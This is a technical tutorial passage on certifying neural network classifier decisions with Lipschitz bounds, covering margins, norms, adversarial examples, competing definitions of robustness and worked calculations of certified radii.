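# Certifying classifier decisions from Lipschitz bounds: margins, certified radii and certified fractions

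## Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. To certify one of its decisions is to prove that the decision would stay the same for every input within a stated distance of the given one. One kind of proof uses the winning class's lead in score and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed for such proofs, describe this guarantee as requiring the least computation of any now known, because it takes one forward pass, that is, one ordinary run of the network.

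### From logits to a decision

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one number per class, called the *logit* or score of that class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. If a network with three classes returns logits of 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3, it predicts the first class. Many networks then apply softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers summing to one, here about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it does not change the prediction, and a certificate need only cover the part of the network before it, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) observe in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

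The *margin* is the winning logit minus the largest other logit, in the example 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. Write $F_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ on the input $x$, and $c$ for the predicted class. Then

$$m(x) = F_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} F_j(x).$$

Papers differ on which class they measure the margin from. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the true class, so if the second class were the right answer in the example, their margin would be −1.5. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states its main robustness theorem for the predicted class. A margin defined that way is never negative, and one can compute it for unlabelled inputs.

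The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit, so the margin there is zero. When an input crosses the boundary, the prediction jumps from one class to another even though the logits change smoothly.

The margin is measured in units of score, which are arbitrary, so a large margin need not mean a large distance from the boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the margin in the example to 15 without changing any decision or moving the boundary. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish the margin between logits from the *input margin*, the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Brau and colleagues plot the two against each other around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. For an ordinary 56-layer image network, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a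 straight-line distance of about 0.07 in pixel space. For a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant, the margin falls slowly, and the prediction provably stays the same out to a distance of about 0.24.

### Measuring a change to the input

A *perturbation* is a vector $\delta$ of changes, one for each number in the input, so that the altered input is $x + \delta$. A *norm* assigns such a vector a size. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$ the $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.4.

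The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms hardly differ on three numbers, but on an image they can rank the sizes of two changes differently. For example, a 28-by-28 grey image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 in both.

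The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ is the largest size of change under consideration, measured in a specified norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 but doesn't allow a single pixel to change from black to white. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows the single-pixel change, but in an image with more than 100 pixels it rules out changing every pixel by 0.1. A budget of 0.1 is substantial on this scale but invisible if pixel values run from 0 to 255.

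### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term *adversarial example* for an input deliberately altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. To find one, they chose a wrong class and used optimisation to search for the smallest change in $\ell_2$ norm that made the network output that class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every network they studied and each sample image, they found a misclassified image that people could hardly tell from the original.

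Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. This made the digits almost unreadable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Their adversarial changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, and a small network that misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary test digits misclassified all the altered ones.

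A linear score shows why random and worst-case perturbations of the same size have different effects. Suppose the gap between two logits is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ has 784 inputs and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Adding 0.1 or −0.1 to each input at random typically moves the gap by only about 0.14, because the effects mostly cancel. If the sign of each change instead matches the sign of its weight, every change increases the gap, for a total of $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92$. The perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 in both cases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the general point that the $\ell_\infty$ size of a change need not grow with the number of inputs, while its effect on the score can grow in proportion to that number.

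The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit perturbation that negates a linear classifier's score $w \cdot x$. It shifts every input by $2|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_1$, each in the direction that works against the current score, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that sum is 39.2, so moving every input by about 0.077 turns a gap of 1.5 into −1.5.

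One could try to measure a classifier's resistance by its accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a search for harmful perturbations. A successful attack proves that the decision can change, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. Most searches follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and some defences do little more than make the gradient useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the search may then fail although there are as many harmful perturbations as before. Attack-based testing has a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them against attacks designed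 for those defences.

### The Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant replaces the search with a limit that holds for all perturbations at once. For a function $f$ of one variable, it is a number $L$ such that

$$|f(u) - f(v)| \le L\,|u - v| \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

A function that rises with slope 2 up to $x = 1$ and with slope 0.5 from there on has Lipschitz constant 2, so a step of 0.4 can change its output by at most 0.8. A step of that size from $x = 0$ changes the output by exactly 0.8, but one from $x = 3$ changes it by only 0.2. The steepest part of the function determines the constant, so the bound overstates the change everywhere else. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line, because its slope grows without limit.

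Any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant is also valid. In the example, 3 would satisfy the definition and 1 would not. The best constant is the smallest valid one, which for a smooth function of one variable equals its steepest slope. Luo and colleagues correct the constant given in earlier literature for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, from 1 to the exact value of 1/4. Bounds based on the old figure were still true but looser than necessary. A figure below 1/4 would have invalidated the proofs that relied on it.

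For a network, $F(x)$ is the whole vector of logits and the definition reads

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on the norms used to measure changes in the input and output. The linear gap above has a constant of 1.4 when the $\ell_2$ norm measures the input change, and 39.2 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. $L$ describes how the logits change, not the decision. Brau and colleagues remark that no classifier can itself be Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer, because its output jumps at the decision boundary, so "a Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for one whose score function is Lipschitz.

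The Lipschitz bound must hold for all pairs of inputs, so $L$ is a worst case over every possible pair, including images of pure static that no one would submit. A network's scores may change slowly around every real photograph, and $L$ may still be very large because of a region far from any of them.

Szegedy and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They treated the network as a cascade in which each layer acts on the output of the one before, bounded how much each layer could amplify a change, and multiplied the bounds. For AlexNet, an image network, the bounds for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly 793,000, so the calculation cannot rule out that a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.001 moves the logits by almost 800. The paper cautions that these are upper bounds,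 and that a large one does not imply that adversarial examples exist. Whether a bound is small enough depends on the margin, since a decision is safe when its margin exceeds the most by which it can shrink within the perturbation budget.

### Stable, correct and proved stable

A prediction is *stable* at a given budget if no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. It is *correct* if the predicted class is the right one. It is *proved stable*, or certified, if a valid calculation has shown that it is stable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that such a proof holds at that input against every adversary who keeps to the stated norm and budget, whatever method they use.

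A proof implies stability if the method is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the budget. A stable prediction may still have no available proof. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network trained on heavily altered copies of its data, which may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. Their other example is a linear classifier, which has an exact formula for the distance to its boundary. The formula makes proofs easy, but the distances it can prove are tiny if the classifier's margins are small.

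A certificate does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If a network labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" with a wide enough lead, the usual calculation shows that the label remains "dog" throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper critical of how researchers present certificates, add that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest input with a different *predicted* class. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore have a certificate of its own, and the nearest change of class may be back to the right answer. A classifier that returns the same class for every input has a certificate everywhere, but with ten equally common classes it would be right a tenth of the time. A certified fraction, which counts all certified predictions, therefore needs to be distinguished from certified accuracy, which counts only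 the correct ones.

A prediction that is correct and certified for an input can still be wrong elsewhere within the budget if the budget is large enough to change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. That budget can bring a black pixel to 0.4 and a white one to 0.6, which are similar greys. They altered digits within this budget to make people read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand. The samples were small, but the failure follows from the definitions, because a prediction that provably stays constant over a region where the right answer varies must be wrong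 somewhere in it. Edits by hand changed the human reading of 26% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and of 88% at 0.4.

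## Why a bound on score movement alone does not settle the decision

A tester with a Lipschitz bound can test whether any perturbation within a given budget can move the scores by more than a chosen tolerance, or whether any such perturbation can change the decision. People use the word "robust" for passing either test, but passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

### Four definitions of robustness

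*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness behind common methods of training robust networks. Each definition places a condition on every $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input $x$.

| Definition | Requirement for every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Standard robustness | $\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert \le T$, for a fixed tolerance $T$ |
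| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert \le L \lVert x' - x \rVert$ |
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the largest score at $x'$ |
| Strong classification robustness | The probability of the correct class at $x'$ exceeds a fixed value $\eta$ |

Standard and Lipschitz robustness limit how far a network's outputs move, and a tester checks them by comparing the movement with the limit. The two classification definitions concern the label and refer to the correct class, so a network that gives the same wrong label everywhere near an input fails them.

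Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with a tolerance of $L\varepsilon$, because the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The converse does not hold for a score that is flat except for one climb of slope 100 over a distance of 0.001. This score never changes by more than 0.1, so it meets a tolerance of 0.1 for every budget $\varepsilon$. But for an input at the foot of the climb, it satisfies Lipschitz robustness only if $L$ is at least 100.

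Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when $\eta$ is above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability must be the most probable one. With $\eta = 0.4$, the correct class could have a probability of 0.41 while another class has 0.55, and the classifier would then choose the wrong class.

The movement definitions do not imply the classification definitions, and the classification definitions do not imply the movement definitions. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a handwritten 7. The network gives the first image an 85% probability of being a 7. If a perturbation lowers this to 83%, the movement is small and the label stays the same. If it lowers it to 45%, the movement is large and the label becomes 9. The two kinds of definition agree in both cases. They disagree on the second image, which is ambiguous, with only a 51% probability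 of being a 7. A fall to 49% changes the label even though the movement is tiny, and a rise to 91% keeps the label even though the movement is large.

The difference also appeared in tests of small, real networks trained on images of clothing and of traffic signs. The tests ran Marabou, a program that tries to prove properties of neural networks, on 200 test images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10 for outputs that could range from −100 to 100. The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness met the tolerance on all the images, but Marabou proved classification robustness on only 34% of them. For the traffic-sign network the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Ordinary misclassification probably explains little of the shortfall, because networks trained in the same way, but with 100 units in the first layer instead of 30, classified 87% of the clothing and 93% of the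 signs correctly.

The tolerance in this experiment was also loose. Lipschitz robustness with $L = 10$, the value targeted in training, would have limited the movement to $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, but Marabou could not prove this stronger property for any image.

### One input or every input

The definitions so far are local, since they concern the neighbourhood of one input. A global version requires the same property at every input. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that making the definitions global affects score movement and decisions very differently.

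Global Lipschitz robustness, for any budget $\varepsilon$, is equivalent to having a Lipschitz constant of $L$, because the straight line between two distant inputs can be divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, and the bounds on the steps add up to the bound for the whole line. Local Lipschitz robustness is much weaker. Wurm's example is a function that equals $x$ when $x$ is rational and 0 otherwise. Its value is never further from 0 than $x$ is, so at the input 0 it is Lipschitz robust with $L = 1$ for every budget, but it is discontinuous at every other point. A local result at $x$ therefore bounds how much the score changes between $x$ and its neighbours, which is enough to certify $x$, but it gives no Lipschitz bound between two of those neighbours.

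Global classification robustness almost never holds. Wurm uses a version in which every decision must be stable, meaning that the label must stay the same whether or not it is correct. Any path from an input of one class to an input of another can be divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. The label changes at some step, so the input just before that step is not stable. The only exceptions are artificial functions whose scores tie exactly throughout a strip between the classes, so that either label counts as the prediction there. Even with a global bound on score movement, a useful classifier therefore has some unstable decisions.

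Even the local questions are hard to answer exactly. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, Wurm proves that checking standard, Lipschitz or classification robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ norm is co-NP-complete. Once someone finds a perturbation that breaks one of these properties, it is quick to verify, but no known method can efficiently prove for every network that no such perturbation exists.

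Wurm also shows how to turn a question about score movement into one about classification. He builds a larger network whose outputs are the changes in each score relative to $x$, with both signs, plus one extra output fixed at the tolerance. The fixed output remains the largest exactly as long as no score has moved by more than the tolerance. The tolerance acts as a lead that is the same for every input, whereas in the original classifier each input has its own lead.

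### The same decisions on a different scale

Suppose a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of $L = 1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and the perturbation budget is $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The gap between any two logits can move by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon \approx 0.707$, with the factor $\sqrt{2}$ because both logits can move at once. A tester who accepts gap movements of up to 1 will pass this network. But if four inputs have margins of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, only the last two margins exceed 0.707, so only those two inputs are certified.

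Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the Lipschitz constant, the bound and the margins by 10 as well.

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10 |
| Largest possible gap movement at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.707 | 7.07 |
| Check against a tolerance of 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Margins of the four inputs | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2.0 | 2, 5, 9, 20 |
| Certified inputs | The last two | The last two |

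The check has gone from a pass to a clear fail, but the network makes the same decisions as before and the same two inputs have certificates. Dividing the logits by 10 instead lowers the largest possible movement to 0.0707, so the network would pass even at a tolerance of 0.1. A developer could therefore meet any tolerance by shrinking the logits, without making any decision safer.

Requiring every network to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 would prevent this rescaling, but it would not constrain the decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, under a mild condition on the classes, any two-class decision rule has a 1-Lipschitz score whose sign reproduces it. One such score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The boundary can still be arbitrarily intricate and pass very close to every test image. Because the constraint limits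 the slope of the score, the margins and certified radii would then be tiny.

### What a pass implies

If a proof shows that the gap between the winning logit and any other logit moves by less than a tolerance $T$ within the budget, every input with a margin above $T$ is certified, because no other logit can overtake the winning one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that, for any classifier and any perturbation, if the label changes, the margin on the clean input was at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the $\ell_2$ distance that the logits moved.

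When an input's margin is below the certification limit, the Lipschitz bound and the margin do not determine whether its decision can change. For example, suppose one network has a single input $x$ and logits of $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, and a second network is the same except that it first replaces $x$ by 0.1 whenever $x$ is smaller than that. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and at $x = 0.354$ both have a margin of 0.5, below the limit of 0.707 for a perturbation budget of 0.5. Lowering $x$ by 0.5 takes the gap between the logits to −0.21 in the first network, which changes its decision. In the second network the gap never falls below 0.14, so its decision cannot change.

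Recording only a pass also discards information about the bound. In the example with four inputs, a pass at a tolerance of 1 certifies only the input with a margin of 2.0, while the bound of 0.707 also certifies the input with a margin of 0.9. After the rescaling, the check fails, but the bound of 7.07 still certifies both inputs. It is therefore better to compare the bound with each margin than with a single tolerance.

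Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, include the margin in their definition of global robustness. They argue that earlier global analyses, which measured the largest change in the outputs, could not capture the property one wants from a classifier, that its label does not change. Their definition requires a stable label only for inputs whose margin reaches a threshold, and they search for the smallest threshold that works. For a budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on this threshold, since every input with a larger margin is safe.

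Their program computes the threshold by solving an optimisation problem over all possible inputs. One test was to find how large the margin of a 2 must be to ensure that a black 3-by-3 square in the middle of the digit cannot change the classification to 3. The program found the exact answer within a three-hour limit. Methods that only sampled inputs gave thresholds about three times too low because they missed the worst cases. Across all the tests, the program often returned a range instead of an exact value, but the range averaged 1.9 wide, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. Because the method covers every input, including meaningless noise, the threshold may be higher than real images require.

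Other definitions replace the margin with the probability the network assigns to its prediction. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires all the neighbours of a high-confidence input to share its label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) relaxes this by requiring two neighbouring inputs to share a label only if the network is confident about both. Under the relaxed definition, an attacker may still be able to turn a confident "3" into an unconfident "1". The guarantee is useful if the system rejects unconfident answers, but it doesn't show that the original decision is stable.

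### A check that a valid bound cannot fail

Some testers compare the bound with observed score movements instead of with a tolerance. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) did this for networks that decode imagined movements from brain signals. It multiplied the layers' bounds to get a Lipschitz constant $L$, perturbed the signals both at random and along the gradient, and checked that the outputs never moved by more than $L\varepsilon$. EEGNet, one of the decoders, passed for all nine people in the data, but a separate attack at a budget of 0.25 reduced its accuracy by 25.7%.

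If $L$ was valid, the check had to pass, because the definition of a Lipschitz constant rules out a larger movement. A failure would have revealed a mistake in the constant or in the code. A pass on some perturbations does not prove that the constant is valid, and it does not show how many decisions can change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* gives a similar warning about checking the margin condition with a movement measured on the same pair of inputs, since the result is mathematically guaranteed and the check tests only the implementation.

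Bindra presents the result as a certificate that holds while the task fails, and he recognises that the check limits output movement rather than errors. The two findings are compatible because, if the constant is valid, every input whose label the attack changed had a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. Comparing the bound with the margins would have left all of those inputs uncertified.

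### A margin alone is no better

The margin alone does not settle the decision either, because the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can shrink. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary one, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07. The other, a 1-Lipschitz network, had a certified radius of about 0.24. Its margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance, so that radius corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Although this margin is thirty times smaller, the 1-Lipschitz network's decision is guaranteed to more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 lost its margin.

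The ResNet-56 figures also give a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. The gap falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average slope of about 146, so any valid constant for the gap is at least about 146, and any valid constant for the whole vector of logits is at least about 103. With such a constant, the margin of 10.2 can certify a radius of at most 0.07. Ranking the two networks by their margins alone would put them in the wrong order.

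### Outputs with no class boundary

A pass-or-fail check on how far the output moves is the right test when the output is used directly and not turned into a label. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case. A small neural network takes six numbers that describe a simulated drone's position and motion, and computes how far to shift the drone's centre of mass to steer it. The network has one continuous output and no classes, so it has no runner-up and no margin.

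The rescaling problem disappears too. Multiplying a classifier's logits by 10 doesn't change its labels, but multiplying the drone's steering command by 10 would change its flight. Because the command has a physical meaning, an engineer can choose a tolerance based on how large a change the drone can withstand. The same applies to a classifier if people act on its probabilities. A doctor who reads "51%" on one scan and "91%" on an almost identical one has reason to complain even if the label is the same, which is why Casadio and colleagues count that jump as a failure.

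Kessler and colleagues trained one controller to imitate a conventional one and another with additional training against perturbations. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the output stayed within a tolerance around each training example. They had intended to check Lipschitz robustness, but the software could not include the distance between inputs in the formula, so they used a fixed tolerance of $L^*/\varepsilon$ for a chosen value $L^*$. They note that this amounts to standard robustness.

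The pass rates depended heavily on the tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the ordinary controller passed on 17.0% of the examples and the specially trained one on 23.9%. At a tolerance of 0.1, the rates were 98.5% and 99.7%. The formula also makes the test much weaker than the Lipschitz condition. With $L^* = 0.00001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a Lipschitz bound would allow the output to move by at most 0.00000001, a million times less than the tolerance of 0.01. So a high pass rate supports the claim that the output stays within the tolerance, but not that the controller has a Lipschitz constant of $L^*$.

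Even if each command changes only slightly, the errors can build up over a flight and take the drone off course. Kessler and colleagues therefore also computed every position the drone could reach from a range of starting heights, with the other five starting values fixed. After 20 seconds, the specially trained controller had kept it within the required distance of its target line, but the ordinary one had not. They caution that part of the difference may come from how well each network had learned to steer.

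Certifying a choice brings back a decision boundary. This drone pitches down when the controller's output is above 0.187 and up when it is below. Kessler and colleagues also wanted to prove that the controller always commands the drone to pitch down when it is far enough above the line. That proof depends on both how far the output can move and how far it is from 0.187, which acts as a margin. For the ordinary controller, the proof succeeded only at heights of at least 46 above the line, on the scale of their model, and for the specially trained one, at least 30. They judged even 30 too large to be of practical use.

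## The margin condition and its constants

A prediction can change only if another class's logit reaches the winning one, so a certificate has to bound how much the gap between the winning logit and each of the others can shrink. The proof is short, and the main thing to get right is the numerical factor, which depends on whether the Lipschitz constant $L$ is for one logit, the gap between two logits or the whole vector of logits.

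### From gaps to a radius

For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$, write $g_j(x) = F_c(x) - F_j(x)$ for the winner's lead over class $j$. The margin $m(x)$ is the smallest of these gaps. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$ can shrink the gap to class $j$ by more than $B_j$. Then for every such perturbation $\delta$,

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - B_j.$$

If $g_j(x) > B_j$ for every rival $j$, all the gaps stay positive, so the winning logit remains the largest and the prediction cannot change.

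A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole logit vector gives the bounds $B_j$. Within the budget, the vector moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose this movement is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, and let $a$ be the change in the winner's logit and $b$ the change in class $j$'s. The gap shrinks by $b - a$, and $a^2 + b^2$ is at most $(L\varepsilon)^2$. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, with equality when the winner's logit falls by $L\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ and class $j$'s rises by the same amount.

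The bound is the same for every other class, so checking the runner-up is enough. The prediction is certified if $m(x) > \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, and the certified radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a global Lipschitz constant. Their proof bounds the change in the margin itself, so it has to allow for the runner-up at $x + \delta$ being different from the runner-up at $x$. They do this by showing that the largest of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them. Checking every gap separately, as above, makes this step unnecessary.

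For other output norms only the factor $\sqrt{2}$ changes. A gap is a weighted sum of the logits, with weight 1 on the winner, −1 on class $j$ and 0 on the rest. Luo and colleagues use Hölder's inequality, which limits the change in a weighted sum to the size of the weights times the size of the change. If the $\ell_p$ norm measures the change in the logits, the conjugate norm $\ell_q$ measures the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Two weights of size 1 have an $\ell_q$ norm of $2^{1/q}$, so the certified radius is

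$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}.$$

The denominator is $\sqrt{2}\,L$ for the $\ell_2$ norm, $2L$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $L$ for $\ell_1$. Luo and colleagues write the factor multiplying $L$ as $2^{1-1/p}$, which gives the same values.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, derive the formula from the opposite direction. They assume that another class has tied with the winner and ask how far the logit vector must have moved. The smallest movement that produces a tie brings the two logits to their midpoint. If the logits are 3.1 and 1.9, both move by 0.6 to reach 2.5, so the logit vector moves $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. With $L = 1$, the input must have moved at least that far.

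### Matching the factor to the norm

The factor depends on the norm in which $L$ measures the output. The earlier network with one input $x$ and logits $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$ has a gap of $\sqrt{2}\,x$, which shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ per unit change in $x$. Each output norm gives this network a different Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constant by the factor for that norm always gives $\sqrt{2}$.

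| Output norm | Factor $2^{1/q}$ | Lipschitz constant | Factor × constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 0.707 | 1.414 |

The three products agree here because the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In general they differ, and a tester with several valid constants can use whichever gives the largest radius.

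Combining the constant from one row with the factor from another can make the proof invalid. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 0.707, and the decision changes once $x$ falls by more than 0.5. Using the $\ell_\infty$ constant of 0.707 with the $\ell_2$ factor gives a radius of 0.707, which is too large. Leaving the factor out of the $\ell_2$ calculation gives the same radius. Using the $\ell_2$ constant with the $\ell_\infty$ factor gives 0.354, which is valid but smaller than necessary.

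The input norm does not affect the factor because $L$ already accounts for it, and the radius is measured in that same norm. For example, if $L$ bounds the $\ell_2$ change in the logits per unit of $\ell_\infty$ change in the input, the factor is $\sqrt{2}$ and the result is an $\ell_\infty$ radius. The rule "use $2L$ for $\ell_\infty$" assumes that $L$ is defined with the $\ell_\infty$ norm for both the input and the logits, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

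A tester can also convert a radius from one input norm to another. On an image with 784 pixels, a change of at most $s$ to each pixel has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $28s$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $r/28$. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on images of this size to have large certified radii and obtained a median $\ell_2$ radius of 1.02, which they convert to 0.036 in $\ell_\infty$. They acknowledge that a method designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which takes more computation, had guaranteed the decisions on more than 94% of examples at a budget of 0.1 with the same network design. The $\ell_2$ radius gives a stronger guarantee against changes concentrated in a few pixels. A change to a single pixel has a norm of at most 1, so for more than half of the images no such change could alter the prediction.

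With ordinary training, the same network had a median certified radius of only 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in about nine pixels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### Ties

A budget of $\varepsilon$ includes perturbations of size exactly $\varepsilon$, so the margin must be strictly greater than $2^{1/q} L\varepsilon$. If the margin equals this bound, a perturbation may make two logits equal, and the prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties.

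In the network with logits $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, the input $x = -0.5$ is classified as the second class and has a certified radius of 0.5. Adding exactly 0.5 makes both logits zero. A program that picks the first of two equal logits then returns the first class, so the prediction changes at the radius itself. For $x = 0.5$, subtracting 0.5 produces the same tie, but this rule preserves the prediction.

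Published versions differ on whether the guarantee covers perturbations equal to the radius. Zhang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues cover only strictly smaller perturbations. Brau and colleagues include equality, which is correct only if ties go to the original class. Tsuzuku and colleagues allow equality in their condition but conclude only that the perturbed margin is at least zero, so a tie remains possible. They claim protection only against perturbations smaller than the radius. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the strict inequality has no drawback and also prevents certification when the top two logits already tie on the clean input.

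### Three certificates for one input

Suppose a network has $L = 1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and assigns an input the logits 3.1, 1.9 and 1.6. The top logit exceeds the second by 1.2 and the third by 1.5.

The simplest certificate bounds each logit in its own interval. No logit can change by more than the whole logit vector does, so under a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ the top logit stays at or above $3.1 - \varepsilon$, and the others rise to at most $1.9 + \varepsilon$ and $1.6 + \varepsilon$. The top logit's interval lies above the second's if $3.1 - \varepsilon > 1.9 + \varepsilon$, so the certified radius is 0.60.

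The global constant treats the logits together. It allows the gap to shrink by at most $1.414\,\varepsilon$, so the radius is $1.2/1.414 \approx 0.85$.

Pairwise constants bound each gap directly. Let $L_{cj}$ be a Lipschitz constant for $F_c - F_j$. The gap to class $j$ can shrink by at most $L_{cj}\varepsilon$, with no further factor, because $L_{cj}$ already describes the difference between the two logits. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, derive the radius

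$$r(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{F_c(x) - F_j(x)}{L_{cj}}.$$

If the first class has a margin of 1.2 over the second and 1.5 over the third, and the pairwise Lipschitz constants are 0.8 and 1.25 respectively, then the second class's score cannot exceed the first's within a distance of $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$, and the third's cannot within $1.5/1.25 = 1.2$. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 1.2.

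| Certificate | Distance ruled out for class 2 | Distance ruled out for class 3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Global constant | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise constants | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

All three results are valid for the same input and network. They all certify the decision at a budget of 0.5, but only the pairwise constants certify it at a budget of 1.

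The third class sets the pairwise radius although it is not the runner-up. Its score starts further below the winner's but can close the gap faster. A program that divides the margin by the runner-up's pairwise constant would report a radius of 1.5, but the third class might already have won at that distance. Dividing the margin by the largest pairwise constant is safe but gives only $1.2/1.25 = 0.96$. To get the full radius, the program has to divide each rival's score gap by its pairwise constant and take the smallest result.

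### Where the pairwise constants come from

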